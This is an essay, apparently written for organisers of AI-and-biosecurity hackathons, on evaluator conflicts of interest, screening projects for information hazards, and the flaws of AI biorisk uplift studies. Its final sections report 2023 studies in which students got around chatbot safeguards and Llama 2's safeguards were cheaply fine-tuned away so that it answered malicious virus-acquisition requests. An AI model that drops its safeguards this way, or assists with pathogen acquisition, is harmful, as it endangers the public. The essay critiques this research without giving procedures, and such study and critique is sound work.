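The usual checks for bias did not explain the difference. Sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most checks, and somewhat better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. The bias may come from choices that these checks miss, such as comparing a new drug with a low dose of an old one. Some of the difference could have a cause other than bias, since companies prefer to pay for trials of products they expect to work. The conclusions of sponsored studies also agreed with their results less often, which a careful reader can catch by comparing the two.

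These percentages don't apply directly to AI safety, where a sponsor might want a low score on a test of dangerous abilities and a high one on a test of skill. But AI researchers have at least as much freedom as drug researchers to choose a favourable comparison, and usually no regulator reads their plan beforehand.

Disclosure may also fail to help the people who receive it. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to guess the value of coins in jars that they saw only briefly from a distance. Advisers who had a better look gave them suggestions. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was high. Only some of the guessers advised by the second group were told about this conflict of interest.

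| How the adviser earned more | Average suggestion |
|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | $16.48 |
| High guesses, without disclosure | $20.16 |
| High guesses, with disclosure | $24.16 |

Disclosure thus raised the biased advice by another $4. The guessers discounted the advice, but not by enough, and they did worse than guessers who didn't know about the conflict. The advisers may have exaggerated because they expected the discount, or because they felt that exaggerating was acceptable once the guessers had been warned.

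The advisers in the coin-jar experiment were strangers to the guessers and had no reputation to protect, while a researcher who exaggerates may be challenged by an expert who has the code. The experiment still shows the weakness of a bare warning. If readers learn only that a company paid, they can't tell whether to subtract two points or twenty from its score. The longer Larkfield statement is more useful because it identifies particular prompts, dates and decisions that someone can check.

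### How evaluators protect their independence

Sponsorship matters most for organisations whose business is testing AI companies' models. At the end of September 2026, executives of six companies signed a document promising, among other things, to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), these evaluators have no uniform rules and face an imbalance of power and potential conflicts of interest.

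Apollo Research, which tests models for behaviour such as deception, charges for its work. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), published in November of that year, sets out four rules:

1. Apollo does not accept work if the pay depends on the outcome.
2. It does not take other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate.
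3. It removes anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from the evaluation of that organisation.
4. It does not accept work that would misrepresent its research or results.

Apollo argues for charging a fair market price because evaluation should grow into a normal industry, as other kinds of inspection have, and because evaluators deserve proper pay until a better system exists. This is reasonable, since an evaluator that works for free needs donors, who in effect subsidise safety tests for very rich companies. A market price is also easier to defend than a vague grant, because an outsider can ask what similar work costs.

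Apollo's four rules don't remove the incentive to please a client in the hope of repeat business. The fee for an evaluation can't depend on the result, but the company can hire a gentler evaluator next time. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of Arthur Andersen, an auditor that earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron and overlooked signs of fraud. Apollo's second rule bars some side income of this kind. Publishing the share of its revenue that comes from each company would also help, because an evaluator can more easily afford to lose a client that provides 5% of its income than one that provides 60%.

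METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers might lose control of their most advanced AI agents, takes the opposite approach. It gets most of its funding from donations, has not accepted funding from AI companies, and refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. According to its *Featured Research* page, METR also takes no compensation for its risk assessments. But the companies give it free use of their models, which it calls "significant free tokens", and it uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

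Free tokens are a smaller worry than a fee because they can't be used to pay staff. They still have value, and a company can stop supplying them. METR discloses the tokens on its site but doesn't give their price there, so readers can't tell how much replacing them would cost. METR may also keep some facts about its finances private. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that its six confidentiality levels, from public to tightly restricted, apply to funding and relationships with AI companies as well as to technical secrets.

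The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has tried to set common rules in a standard called AEF-1. Under the clauses Bak-Coleman quotes, a company must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator testing its system, and the evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest. A checklist item covers whether evaluation staff also work for that company or a direct competitor. METR's *Careers* page lists AEF-1 among the standards METR helped write.

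The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), goes further for evaluators who work inside AI companies. They should keep full editorial control and have no other significant business with the company. The company may ask for redactions, but only for a limited time and to protect a short list of interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property. The letter also calls for funding that evaluators can count on even after an unflattering report.

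| | Apollo Research | METR | AI Evaluator Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay from the company under test | Market rate, never tied to the result | None for risk assessments | The letter bars pay tied to findings |
| Other support | No grants or investments outside evaluation contracts | Free model access and tokens | The letter bars other significant business |
| Staff with ties | Stay out of that evaluation if they have a financial interest | METR reduces conflicts where possible and discloses the rest | AEF-1 requires disclosure |

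A sprint team could copy Apollo's ban on pay tied to results, disclose any free tokens it receives, as METR does, and insist on the Forum's limits on redaction.

### The critics' case and the replies

Bak-Coleman considers AEF-1 full of loopholes. Its question about staff covers only people who work for the company at the time of the evaluation, so it misses anyone who recently left or finished consulting for the company, or who is discussing a job there. In one case he cites, a METR evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic during an assessment of the company, and the checklist still recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. In another, a former OpenAI researcher worked on a METR report evaluating OpenAI, and the checklist didn't show the past employment.

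METR deserves some credit in the first case. Bak-Coleman's link leads to the disclosures section of METR's own assessment, so METR appears to have disclosed the talks even though the checklist question didn't require it. But less careful evaluators won't disclose more than the standard requires. Adding "or in the past 36 months, or in discussions about future work" to the question would close most of this gap.

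He also objects that AEF-1 doesn't expressly stop one AI company from controlling the evaluator of another. His example is Goodfire, a start-up that OpenAI announced in November 2026 as an assessor working inside the company. OpenAI's rival Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025. If Anthropic still owns its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake but would not by itself forbid the arrangement. The public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, so this is an example of a gap in the rules, not of a biased evaluation.

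Developers may have influence even over evaluators who take no money. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reviews earlier research showing that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, and that researchers who probe those models risk losing access or facing legal threats.

An evaluator that depends on early access has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, whoever pays its staff. Bak-Coleman raises this problem with AEF-1, which he thinks can't address the use of future access to influence current evaluations.

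The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than the public. A company can advertise that independent experts examined its model even when their contract kept them from looking at the most worrying part.

The evaluators accept some of this. Apollo presents market pay as an arrangement for a field that has not reached an "ideal state", and the Forum concedes in its letter that far more work is necessary. The Forum also responds to the point about access by demanding protection from retaliation, the freedom to publish, and the same access as a company's own highly privileged staff. However, a company that ignores these demands faces no penalty from the Forum.

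Banning everyone who has worked at a company that builds advanced models would exclude many of the best testers, because those companies have much of the knowledge needed to test the models. Time limits and recusal are better than a ban because they keep the expertise and remove people only from decisions they have a stake in.

### Remedies beyond disclosure

Recusal means that a person with a conflict of interest stays out of the decision it affects, though they may still be allowed to discuss it. Bak-Coleman describes the rules of two American heart associations, under which an expert with ties to a drug's maker, or a competing drug's maker, may join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations. A sprint could follow the same rule. A sponsor's employee would answer technical questions about entries in the sponsor's track but score entries only in another track, and mentors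 would never score their own teams.

Moving sponsors' judges to other tracks is easy if there are enough judges. If each of four sponsors supplies three of an event's 40 judges, the organisers have to move at most 12 people. The main drawback is that some judges will know less about their new track, since a specialist in DNA synthesis may be a poor judge of pandemic forecasting. For a narrow track, organisers could let the sponsor's specialist write comments and leave the scoring to others.

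The contract with a sponsor should let the authors publish whatever they find, even if the sponsor dislikes the result, and name the sponsor from the first day. These terms would have prevented Epoch's problem. If the sponsor may read drafts, the contract should set a deadline, list the only acceptable reasons for removing text, and treat silence after the deadline as consent. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) adds that a developer's control over an evaluator's notes and records can also undermine independence. An evaluator who has to hand back the notes will struggle to defend the paper later, even if they were free to publish it.

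A student team has little power to negotiate with a large company, so sprint organisers should agree these terms once on behalf of every team. A team can also turn the sponsor down and pay for the model itself. At $15 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), 1,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each cost $15. That is a small cost for a shorter disclosure, but a team can't buy access to an unreleased model.

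Pooled funding separates the company that pays from the evaluator it pays for. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) treats this separation as a central part of financial independence. Koivula and Tlaie propose that each leading AI company pay about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a shared fund. For companies that spend $19 billion to $100 billion, that is roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them.

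Under this plan, a company could no longer punish a critical assessor by hiring another one. It could still restrict access or stop contributing, unless a law or binding agreement prevented it. Koivula and Tlaie would therefore also give assessors a protected way to report interference, penalise companies that retaliate, and, after a set period, rotate assessors who work with a single company. The drawback of rotation is that each new assessor has to learn how the company's systems work.

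A sprint could pool its sponsors' money in a single prize fund without creating a new institution, and the organisers would choose the tracks and judges themselves. Some sponsors might give less if they couldn't attach their name to a track, but the April event's prizes came to only $6,000, so organisers could do without a sponsor or two.

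## Screening a biosecurity project for dangerous information

A biosecurity paper can be unsafe to publish even if it is accurate and independently reviewed, with its sponsors disclosed. Someone has to work out what a hostile reader could do with the result, and that work has to start earlier than the other checks because a team can't take back a dangerous detail after release the way it can correct a wrong number.

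### Why publication is too late

By the time a sprint team submits its report, any dangerous details may also be in a shared folder, a group chat, a public code repository and the logs of a commercial chatbot, and cutting them from the report would leave those copies in place.

The National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025) records a US workshop on computer-based ("in silico") biology. Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan, an original member of the US government's biosecurity advisory board, argued there that publication is "way too late" to stop dangerous work. He said most people who review papers for such dangers "don't know, really, what the concerns are". Like most biologists, he hadn't heard of the Biological Weapons Convention, the main treaty against these weapons, until he joined the board.

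The board had learned this from two papers submitted in 2011, which described bird flu viruses modified in the laboratory. It first recommended leaving out some of the details. By Imperiale's account, the journals, the authors and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) didn't follow the recommendation, and a World Health Organization panel supported full publication. Because the experiments were finished and the papers written, the only question left was what to publish.

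The American Society for Microbiology then set up a committee to give worrying papers an extra review. By the time of the workshop, the society had asked some authors for changes but had never rejected a paper over safety or security. This may be because few dangerous papers arrive, or because editors find it hard to refuse finished work. Imperiale also worried that authors who find one journal too strict will keep trying others until one accepts their paper.

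Early screening can miss hazards because nobody knows the results yet. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by repeating the assessment. The framework was written for a centre on biological threats at RAND, an American research organisation, and posted without journal peer review. Before a project is approved, the lead researcher fills in a ten-question form, which usually takes less than half an hour. A longer form of 16 questions takes about an hour and is due within eight weeks of the project's start, and never later than its midpoint. The team fills in both forms again after finishing the work but before publication, and managers compare the two sets of answers to find unexpected hazards.

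A sprint team can follow the same pattern in less time. With twenty working hours over two days, it could spend ten minutes on the questions on Friday, before anyone opens a shared folder, and a little longer at the midpoint on Saturday evening, when it has its first results. It should go through them again before submitting, since several judges will read the report even if the public never does.

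The first question on the short form is whether the project is likely to produce an information hazard. A team that answers "no" can skip the later questions about the harm. This avoids delaying harmless projects, but it relies on the judgment of people who, according to Imperiale, often lack awareness of the risks. A second person with some biosecurity knowledge should confirm every "no".

### Working through one project

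In a hypothetical project, a sprint team uses public records to estimate how quickly each of 40 hospitals would notice an unusual outbreak. The fastest would take four days and the slowest three weeks. The team wants to publish a ranking of the hospitals by name and its code.

The team begins by asking who could misuse the result. It should describe a kind of person, what that person can already do, and what they would still lack after reading the paper, rather than just saying "bad actors". In this case, the ranking might interest someone planning a deliberate outbreak who wanted it to go unnoticed for longer. It wouldn't help them obtain or make anything dangerous, so it matters only to the very few people who could already do that.

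The next step is to check what the paper adds to what is already public. Every figure in the ranking comes from a public record, but the records are scattered over dozens of websites, and collecting them took the team most of Saturday. A collection can be hazardous even if no single item in it is. The team can measure how much the collection adds by giving a colleague an hour to reproduce the result from public sources. That works for hospital statistics, but a team with a more dangerous topic should ask an expert instead, since a successful search would create another hazardous file.

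Severity is harder to judge. Atanda and colleagues have the team answer several questions about likelihood and several about consequences, scoring each from 1 to 5. The adjusted averages place the project in a five-by-five grid, and its position determines which of four groups it belongs to.

| Risk group | Recommended action |
|---|---|
| Low | Go ahead without special measures |
| Intermediate | Do the research, but publish it without the hazardous parts, such as methods or sensitive data |
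| High | Do the research, but share the results only with selected people who need them |
| Critical | Don't do the research |

The grid is weakest at assessing unlikely catastrophes, which is where biosecurity most needs it. Atanda and colleagues warn that it can put a 0.01% chance and a 1% chance in the same row. If the feared event would kill 100,000 people, the expected deaths are 10 in one case and 1,000 in the other. They advise judging unlikely catastrophes separately and with particular care. The hospital ranking is a mild case of this, since misuse is very unlikely but late detection could make an outbreak much worse, so a low average score shouldn't be decisive.

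The team then considers whether the paper would still help defenders without the hazardous part. To decide, the team can list who needs which detail. The health ministry needs the full ranking, and each hospital needs its own result. Other researchers need the method, while most readers need only the range of delays and the main causes. The public would therefore lose very little if the team removed the hospitals' names. However, the team would also have to remove the number of beds and the region, because a reader could use them to identify a hospital.

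If a project's only contribution is the dangerous detail, the team will have nothing to publish after redaction, and it's much better to discover this at the start of the weekend than at the end. Findings may also help defenders less than teams tend to assume. In *ideas for ai x bio hackathon projects*, a developer of a DNA screening tool told entrants in April's hackathon that some past reports of weaknesses had not been very useful, because they left it unclear whether the test sequences would still have worked biologically. A short message to the developer before the weekend could have saved both sides the trouble.

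The hospital team could sensibly publish a written description of its method, the range of delays and the main causes, and send the full ranking only to the ministry. If the real code were online, anyone could run it on the public records and rebuild the ranking in minutes, even if the paper left out the hospitals' names. The team can instead publish a version that runs on data from made-up hospitals and let a vetted outsider check the real code.

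### Who decides and for how long

The team shouldn't decide alone whether its information is too dangerous to release, because it wants to publish. At the National Academies workshop, Girish Patangay of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, which funds and builds biological AI models, pointed out that researchers know their own work best. Jennifer Gibson of the data repository Dryad cautioned against making researchers responsible for managing restricted access. Both views can be respected if researchers describe the hazard and someone else makes the decision.

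At RAND's centre, the managers decide. They can call in a review board of inside and outside experts for difficult cases, but the board only advises. This is quick and makes the managers accountable, but they may want to publish as much as the researchers do.

Navaie's code of research practice, described earlier, gives outsiders a bigger role. Whenever a team wants to withhold something, the code requires a meeting of a committee with at least three members: the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no tie to the study, and an outside expert in the subject. A company may replace the outside expert with its own safety team if the expertise needed is proprietary, but a claim that a method reduces catastrophic risk still needs a named outside reviewer. For claims that will be used to justify deployment, Navaie wants a standing body that keeps minutes, like the boards that approve experiments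 on human subjects.

The committee completes and signs a five-part form. For the hospital project it might look like this:

| Part of the form | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale | A person already able to start an outbreak, who could use the ranking to choose a location |
| How plausible and how harmful this is | Very unlikely, but potentially serious |
| Whether redaction, aggregation or controlled access would reduce the risk | Yes, all three |
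| How much to release | Public paper without names or working code; full ranking for the ministry |
| When to reconsider | After 12 months, or earlier if the ministry reports that the slow hospitals have improved |

A public log then records how much the team has released, what categories of material it has withheld, the date of the next review and which committee members signed. Naming the members gives them a reason to be careful and lets critics address them directly. Anyone can object that a restriction is too broad, that the committee wasn't independent enough, or that the review date has passed. Objections go to a new committee, at least half of whose members took no part in the original decision.

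This is a good defence against teams that call a result an information hazard because it is embarrassing. It does less about hazards that teams fail to notice, since the committee meets only when somebody proposes a restriction. Navaie also treats a missing part of the form as a reason to refuse the restriction. That makes sense when a company is hiding an unflattering test, but in biology a team that left a box empty by mistake could end up releasing something dangerous. A safer rule would keep the material private until the form is complete, with a deadline of perhaps two weeks. The appeal could also be stricter, because up to half of the "fresh" committee's members may be judging their own earlier decision.

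The log can also draw attention to the withheld information. An entry such as "names of hospitals" is harmless, but an exact description of a withheld technique could be a useful hint, so some entries will have to be vague. Navaie calls the whole code a proposal that still needs validation. Nobody has shown that such committees make better decisions than a careful editor.

The review date matters because information can become more or less dangerous over time. A weakness becomes less sensitive once defenders have fixed it. But Feilim Mac Gabhann of Johns Hopkins University warned the workshop that later advances can make information dangerous after people have released it as low-risk. He suggested writing conditional rules in advance. For example, a team might decide to extend the restriction on its withheld data if a new tool makes the data easier to misuse, without waiting for the review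 date.

### What the April hackathon did

Before the 2026 AI and biosecurity hackathon, Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues described four safeguards that its organisers had planned. The organisers rejected proposed tracks that would have directly stress-tested biosafety measures. They planned to review submissions for information hazards before publishing them, and to withhold code and data from public release if a reviewer flagged them as lowering barriers to misuse. They also scheduled a session on information hazards and how to disclose them responsibly.

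This is more than many academic workshops do, and ruling out tracks takes the least effort of the four measures, because a team that never starts a dangerous project has no dangerous findings to withhold. But a track only sets the general subject. According to CyberBio26's programme, one of the three winning projects still concerned weaknesses in screening, along with a defence against them. A track on screening will attract such work because people who build screening tools need to know where the tools fail.

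Reviewers of individual submissions therefore have to settle whatever the choice of tracks leaves open, such as how much detail about a weakness a team may publish and whether the affected developers know about it. The organisers' abstract doesn't identify who would do this or define "lowering barriers to misuse". None of the four scoring criteria covered safety, so a judge could give full marks to a report too dangerous to publish. If organisers added a safety score, high marks elsewhere could outweigh a low one, as they can with rigour. A separate yes-or-no safety decision, made before the organisers announce the results, would work better.

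A reviewer with biosecurity knowledge who spent 15 minutes on each of 85 submissions would need about 21 hours, most of it for projects with no real hazard. BlueDot's *Navigating dual-use projects in biosecurity*, guidance from one of the event's co-organisers, treats dual use as a spectrum. Low-risk work on detection or policy should be open, some work needs a controlled setting and experienced collaborators, and some needs serious information security. If each team placed itself on this spectrum on Friday and a reviewer checked the answers, the organisers could spend an hour on each of the ten most worrying reports and five minutes on each of the rest, for a total of about 16 hours.

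### What an automatic flag means

Organisers might consider leaving the sorting to a language model. Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, tried this on bioRxiv, the main preprint server for biology. They collected 52,713 preprints from 2024 and 2025, kept the 2,361 that contained keywords from official lists of dangerous agents and related terms, and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 score the most recent 1,000.

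The model read only the title and abstract. It scored each paper from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria, which were based on the US rules of the time and on categories the researchers had devised. It scored each paper three times, with the criteria in a different order each time, and flagged any paper that averaged 3 or more on any criterion. The model flagged 232 papers, or 23.2%.

The 23.2% applies to 1,000 papers that a keyword search had already picked out, not to the 52,000 screened preprints mentioned in the abstract. If the model flagged the same share of all 2,361 keyword matches, the total would be about 550, or roughly 1% of the full collection. This estimate leaves out any papers the keyword search missed.

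A flag also shows only that an abstract touches on a sensitive subject. Under the scoring rules, a paper could get a 3 for "clear contextual evidence", meaning that its design implied a concern the abstract never stated. A study of how a virus might jump to humans can meet that test and still help people prepare for that jump. If experts would find five of the 1,000 papers dangerous and the model flagged all five, almost 98% of its flags would still be false alarms. The model can also miss dangerous papers, because dangerous details are more likely to be in the methods section or the code, which were not part of its input.

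The scores are not very reliable. Sharma and colleagues measured how well the three runs agreed, using a statistic on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0.80 is the usual standard for firm conclusions. With GPT-4.1, none of the 17 criteria reached 0.80, and the lowest was 0.33. A second model gave the same papers average scores about one-sixth as high. The paper also names several criteria differently in its reliability results than in its definitions, so it is hard to tell which results belong to which criterion.

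To test their method, the researchers also scored 500 bioRxiv papers without the keywords and 500 random arXiv papers. Both groups scored close to zero. This shows that the model gives irrelevant papers low scores, but telling a dangerous virology paper from a harmless one is harder, and no panel of experts checked whether the model can do it. Sharma and colleagues say they don't consider the flagged papers dangerous or their authors negligent. They reasonably suggest that biosafety committees use such tools to decide which submissions an expert should read first. A hackathon could do the same if a person also read some of the unflagged reports.

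### Preprint servers and official rules

A team shouldn't rely on a preprint server to catch dangerous information the team missed. Richard Sever of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Press told the National Academies workshop that bioRxiv and its medical counterpart medRxiv screen for potentially dangerous material, with more thorough review as the apparent risk rises. He added that the servers need more resources and "a process for knowing what is something we should worry about". Sharma and colleagues write that bioRxiv puts speed ahead of detailed risk assessment and hasn't meaningfully updated its dual-use policy since the rise of generative AI.

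arXiv, where AI researchers are more likely to post, doesn't appear to have published a comparable procedure for biological hazards. Its moderators may well stop an obviously dangerous paper, but the content rules described earlier are about matters such as length and type of article. A report on AI and biology can thus go to a server whose moderators mostly know computing.

The current US policy on dual-use research, the United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research, is dated 20 July 2026, and NIH announced it on 28 July. It replaces the 2024 policy on dual-use research and pathogens with pandemic potential, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026). Sharma and colleagues based much of their scoring on the 2024 policy.

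The new policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which broadly means work that could make a biological agent more harmful and have serious consequences for society. Research that might fall under this definition can still be funded after an enhanced review, and an independent body does part of that review. The old policy relied mainly on lists of agents, but the new one can apply to any biological agent. Institutions that receive federal money for life sciences must assess all their proposed and ongoing work in the field, train researchers every year, and monitor some research that the government doesn't fund. Institutions that break the rules can lose funding for up to five years.

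Agencies have up to 120 days to issue guidance, so some details may not be settled until the second half of November. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who favour tighter regulation fear the vague wording could make the rules harder to follow.

Most sprint projects fall outside the policy. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, reports that it covers computational work if it results in a biological agent that meets the definition. Purely computational research is allowed unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person that the government has designated as a concern. The White House science office will set up a group to watch developments where AI and biology meet, so the rules may change. A student whose university receives federal money should still ask the official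 responsible for the policy there, since the university may have stricter rules.

Private funders have a similar gap. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, publishes screening steps for organisations that fund biology. Funders first check whether the research is entirely computational. If it is, NTI refers them to other guidelines, because its own guidelines for computational work are still in development. Sentinel Bio, which sponsored one of April's tracks, is a founding signatory of NTI's agreement among funders to review biosecurity before paying for research. But for a weekend project on a laptop, the event's organisers may be the only outsiders who check for hazards.

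### Too much caution and too little

Groups of reviewers tend towards caution. At the same workshop, James Diggans of the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience described preparing a report with Microsoft on weaknesses in screening software. National Academies records his observation that reviewers' opinions varied widely with their own tolerance for risk. The most cautious reviewers could have outsized influence, since researchers may keep cutting material from a paper until every reviewer is satisfied. If ten reviewers each have an independent 20% chance of objecting to a harmless detail, and one objection is enough to remove it, the detail has about an 11% chance of staying in.

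Nick Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale, a company that builds AI models of proteins, had an easier time. His company asked its reviewers to concentrate on concrete, immediate risks, and they agreed fairly quickly. The instruction is useful for most projects, but it works partly by excluding the remote catastrophes that people disagree about most. It might be better to require every objector to name who would misuse the detail, what missing step it would give them, and what harm would result. The committee could then discuss a remote catastrophe on its merits without letting general unease count as a veto.

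Restriction has drawbacks even when the reviewers agree. EvolutionaryScale left millions of viral sequences out of one model's training data. The model stayed useful overall but became worse at some tasks involving viruses, and Sofroniew acknowledged that this made it less useful to people who use such models to develop vaccines. Withholding material also hides mistakes. If the hospital team's code misreads one column of dates, outside researchers who would have noticed the error can't see the code, and the ministry may send money to the wrong hospitals. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes an arrangement in which an expert committee decides who may see the sensitive material. Such vetted access helps, but fewer people will check the material than if it were public.

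The damage from restricting too little can't be undone. Jim Brase of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory told the workshop that once anybody gets access to a tool, "it's out of your control". A team that withholds too much can publish the rest later, so it has a strong reason to wait when the severity is unclear. But a developer can't fix a weakness it hasn't heard about, so the team should tell the developer straight away, whatever it decides about the public.

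At the workshop, Anthony Gitter of the University of Wisconsin–Madison wanted open science by default, with controls only for very specific reasons. Imperiale questioned that default because dangerous work has become cheaper and more people can do it. For weekend projects, Gitter's default is right for most reports, which contain nothing worth hiding. The few that describe how a safeguard fails should start out private, and the team should have to explain why each detail is safe to publish.

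## Reviewing the science in studies of AI and biological risk

A biosecurity paper can be safe to publish and still be wrong. Governments and AI companies want to know whether chatbots make biological attacks easier, and a wrong answer can do harm whether it overstates or understates the risk. The most direct evidence comes from uplift studies, which measure how much an AI system helps people with a task relevant to misuse. The STREAM reporting standard has only preliminary guidance on these studies, so reviewers need their own checklist.

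### What to demand of an uplift study

Suppose a team gives 20 students a chatbot and asks them to plan a harmless laboratory job, and 12 of them produce a workable plan. The team can't tell from this whether the chatbot helped. It made almost no difference if 20 similar students with a search engine would have produced 11 workable plans, but a large difference if they would have produced only two.

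| Demand | What the reviewer should look for | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| A comparison group with ordinary internet access | Random assignment to the internet alone or the internet plus the AI system | The authors credit the AI system with things people would have found anyway |
| Enough participants | A calculation, made beforehand, of the smallest effect the study could detect | The study misses a real effect, or luck looks like one |
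| A task tied to real laboratory work | Hands-on work, or evidence that success on paper predicts success at the bench | The AI system helps with a step that was never the obstacle |
| An outcome fixed in advance | A dated plan that names the main measure | The authors choose whichever measure came out best |
| Blinded scoring | Scorers who don't know which group produced each result | Scorers who expect AI to help mark its users generously |
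| Limited conclusions | An abstract that names the kind of people and the models tested | Readers apply a result about novices to experts, or a result about old models to new ones |

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) makes a similar request for clear control variables and for tests that resemble real conditions.

The comparison group needs more thought than it used to, because ordinary internet access in 2026 includes search engines that answer many questions with AI. Researchers have to block those features for the comparison group if they want to find out whether AI in general raises the risk. A company deciding whether to release a new model mostly needs to know what the model adds to the tools people already have, so its comparison group should have access to those tools.

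Studies with small groups can detect only very large effects. For example, a study might compare nine people using a chatbot with eight using the internet alone. Even if all eight failed, at least five of the nine chatbot users would have to succeed for the probability of such a gap arising by chance to be below 5% under Fisher's exact test.

### Two fast studies from 2023

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes a one-hour exercise in a course at MIT. Students without a scientific background formed three groups of three or four and asked chatbots, including GPT-4, how a non-expert might cause a pandemic. The paper is based on what each group then reported finding.

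The chatbots gave general guidance on several stages of acquiring a dangerous virus, and one group met no refusals. Soice and colleagues conclude in their abstract that language models "will make pandemic-class agents widely accessible", even to people with little or no laboratory training, once somebody credibly identifies such agents. They recommend outside testing of models before release, removing hazardous papers from training data, and screening all orders for synthetic DNA.

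The exercise meets none of the six demands. It had no comparison group, and the students could also use search engines on their own devices, so nobody can tell how much of what they learned came from the chatbots. It involved no laboratory work. The students had already heard experts discuss biological risks, so they weren't typical novices.

Soice and colleagues acknowledge much of this. In their methods section, they describe the work as "a qualitative classroom exercise", without preregistration, repeated prompts or detailed records, and they write that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert reliably through the whole process. But the methods section comes at the end of the paper, and the abstract's prediction about access is far stronger than an hour of conversation could support.

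A reviewer would also want a clearer statement of interests. The paper recommends universal DNA screening, and one author, Kevin Esvelt, lists an affiliation with the SecureDNA Foundation, which works on such screening. The recommendation may well be right, and the affiliation is on the first page, but readers have to connect the two themselves.

The exercise does support the narrower conclusion that, in 2023, students could get around or avoid the safeguards on several public chatbots within an hour. That claim needs no comparison group because it concerns what the chatbots did rather than how much they helped.

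Later that year, Soice and Esvelt worked with seven other researchers on a hackathon study of open models, *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023). They examined what happens when a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights can run the model and alter it. The researchers recruited 17 people, from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology, and told them to act as openly malicious users seeking a dangerous virus.

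Each participant put requests to two versions of Meta's Llama 2 at the same time, the ordinary version and one given about $200 of extra training to remove its safeguards. Participants could use an answer from either version to write their next question and could search the web as needed.

The ordinary version refused most malicious requests, but the altered one nearly always tried to answer. After one to three hours, no participant had everything needed, though one came very close according to the researchers' own checklist. Gopal and colleagues conclude that releasing the weights of more capable future models will spread the ability to acquire biological weapons, however good the original safeguards are. They propose making developers who release weights liable for catastrophes above a set size and requiring them to insure against that liability.

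This study compared two versions of Llama 2, one with its safeguards removed. It shows that somebody could remove the safeguards cheaply, and that the modified model would then comply with requests. It can't show how much the model helped, because nobody tried the same task with only a search engine. Participants also used both versions together, so what they learned from one could improve their questions to the other.

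The scoring is another weak point. Esvelt outlined the possible routes, wrote the checklist and drafted the paper, which doesn't mention blinding. Whenever participants missed a piece of information, the researchers asked the altered model for it themselves and found that the model could supply it. They also report that the model could guide a user along the easiest route in 30 minutes, provided the user recognised and ignored its mistakes, which a novice often can't do.

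Gopal and colleagues anticipate the objection that all the information was already public. They reply that language models save time and make technical subjects easier to understand, which is plausible. But a claim that models save time needs a comparison group without the model at least as much as a claim that they provide secret information.

### How the 2023 papers entered the policy debate

Later accounts of the MIT paper sometimes left out its caveats. The Decoder covered it under the headline *Chatbots allow people with no lab training to create pandemic viruses*, although nobody in the exercise entered a laboratory. The article also called it a field study by "Cambridge and Harvard Universities", apparently confusing the University of Cambridge with the city in Massachusetts. *Enhancing biosecurity with language models*, a research agenda, lists the MIT paper among empirical evaluations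 that found AI could improve people's attempts to plan an attack, at least to some extent, but the exercise had no way to measure an improvement.

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, also cited it in a 2023 policy paper on whether companies should release the weights of highly capable models. In *Propaganda or science* (2023), a LessWrong post, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn traced every citation on biological risk in GovAI's paper. Some led to statements by AI companies based on data that outsiders could not see. The rest, according to 1a3orn, ultimately depended on one experiment without a control group.

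1a3orn proposed two tests for such evidence. Researchers should show that a model provides something people can't easily get elsewhere, and that lacking it is a real obstacle to making a weapon. If acquiring materials or doing the physical work is nearly all the difficulty, better explanations add little. The comparison group in the checklist addresses the first test, and the laboratory task addresses the second.

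Some commenters pointed out that GovAI had not called for a ban on existing open models and had said in a footnote that it didn't claim they were already too risky. 1a3orn accepted that the post should have paid more attention to this, but argued that the GovAI paper's factual claims were about distant future models while its recommendations were about near-term action. One of the paper's co-authors accepted the criticism of the literature it cited and of how strongly it had put the case.

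One of the hackathon paper's authors also replied, agreeing that a search-engine control group would have made the study much more rigorous. The team had considered one but decided against it. The author conceded that the paper therefore did not show that the open models of the time raised the risk from non-experts, but still expected more capable open models to raise it, because a good model works like a cheap expert tutor.

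That concession settles the dispute about what the experiment showed. The argument about tutors may still be right, and later researchers could test it by giving one group the tutor and another the internet.

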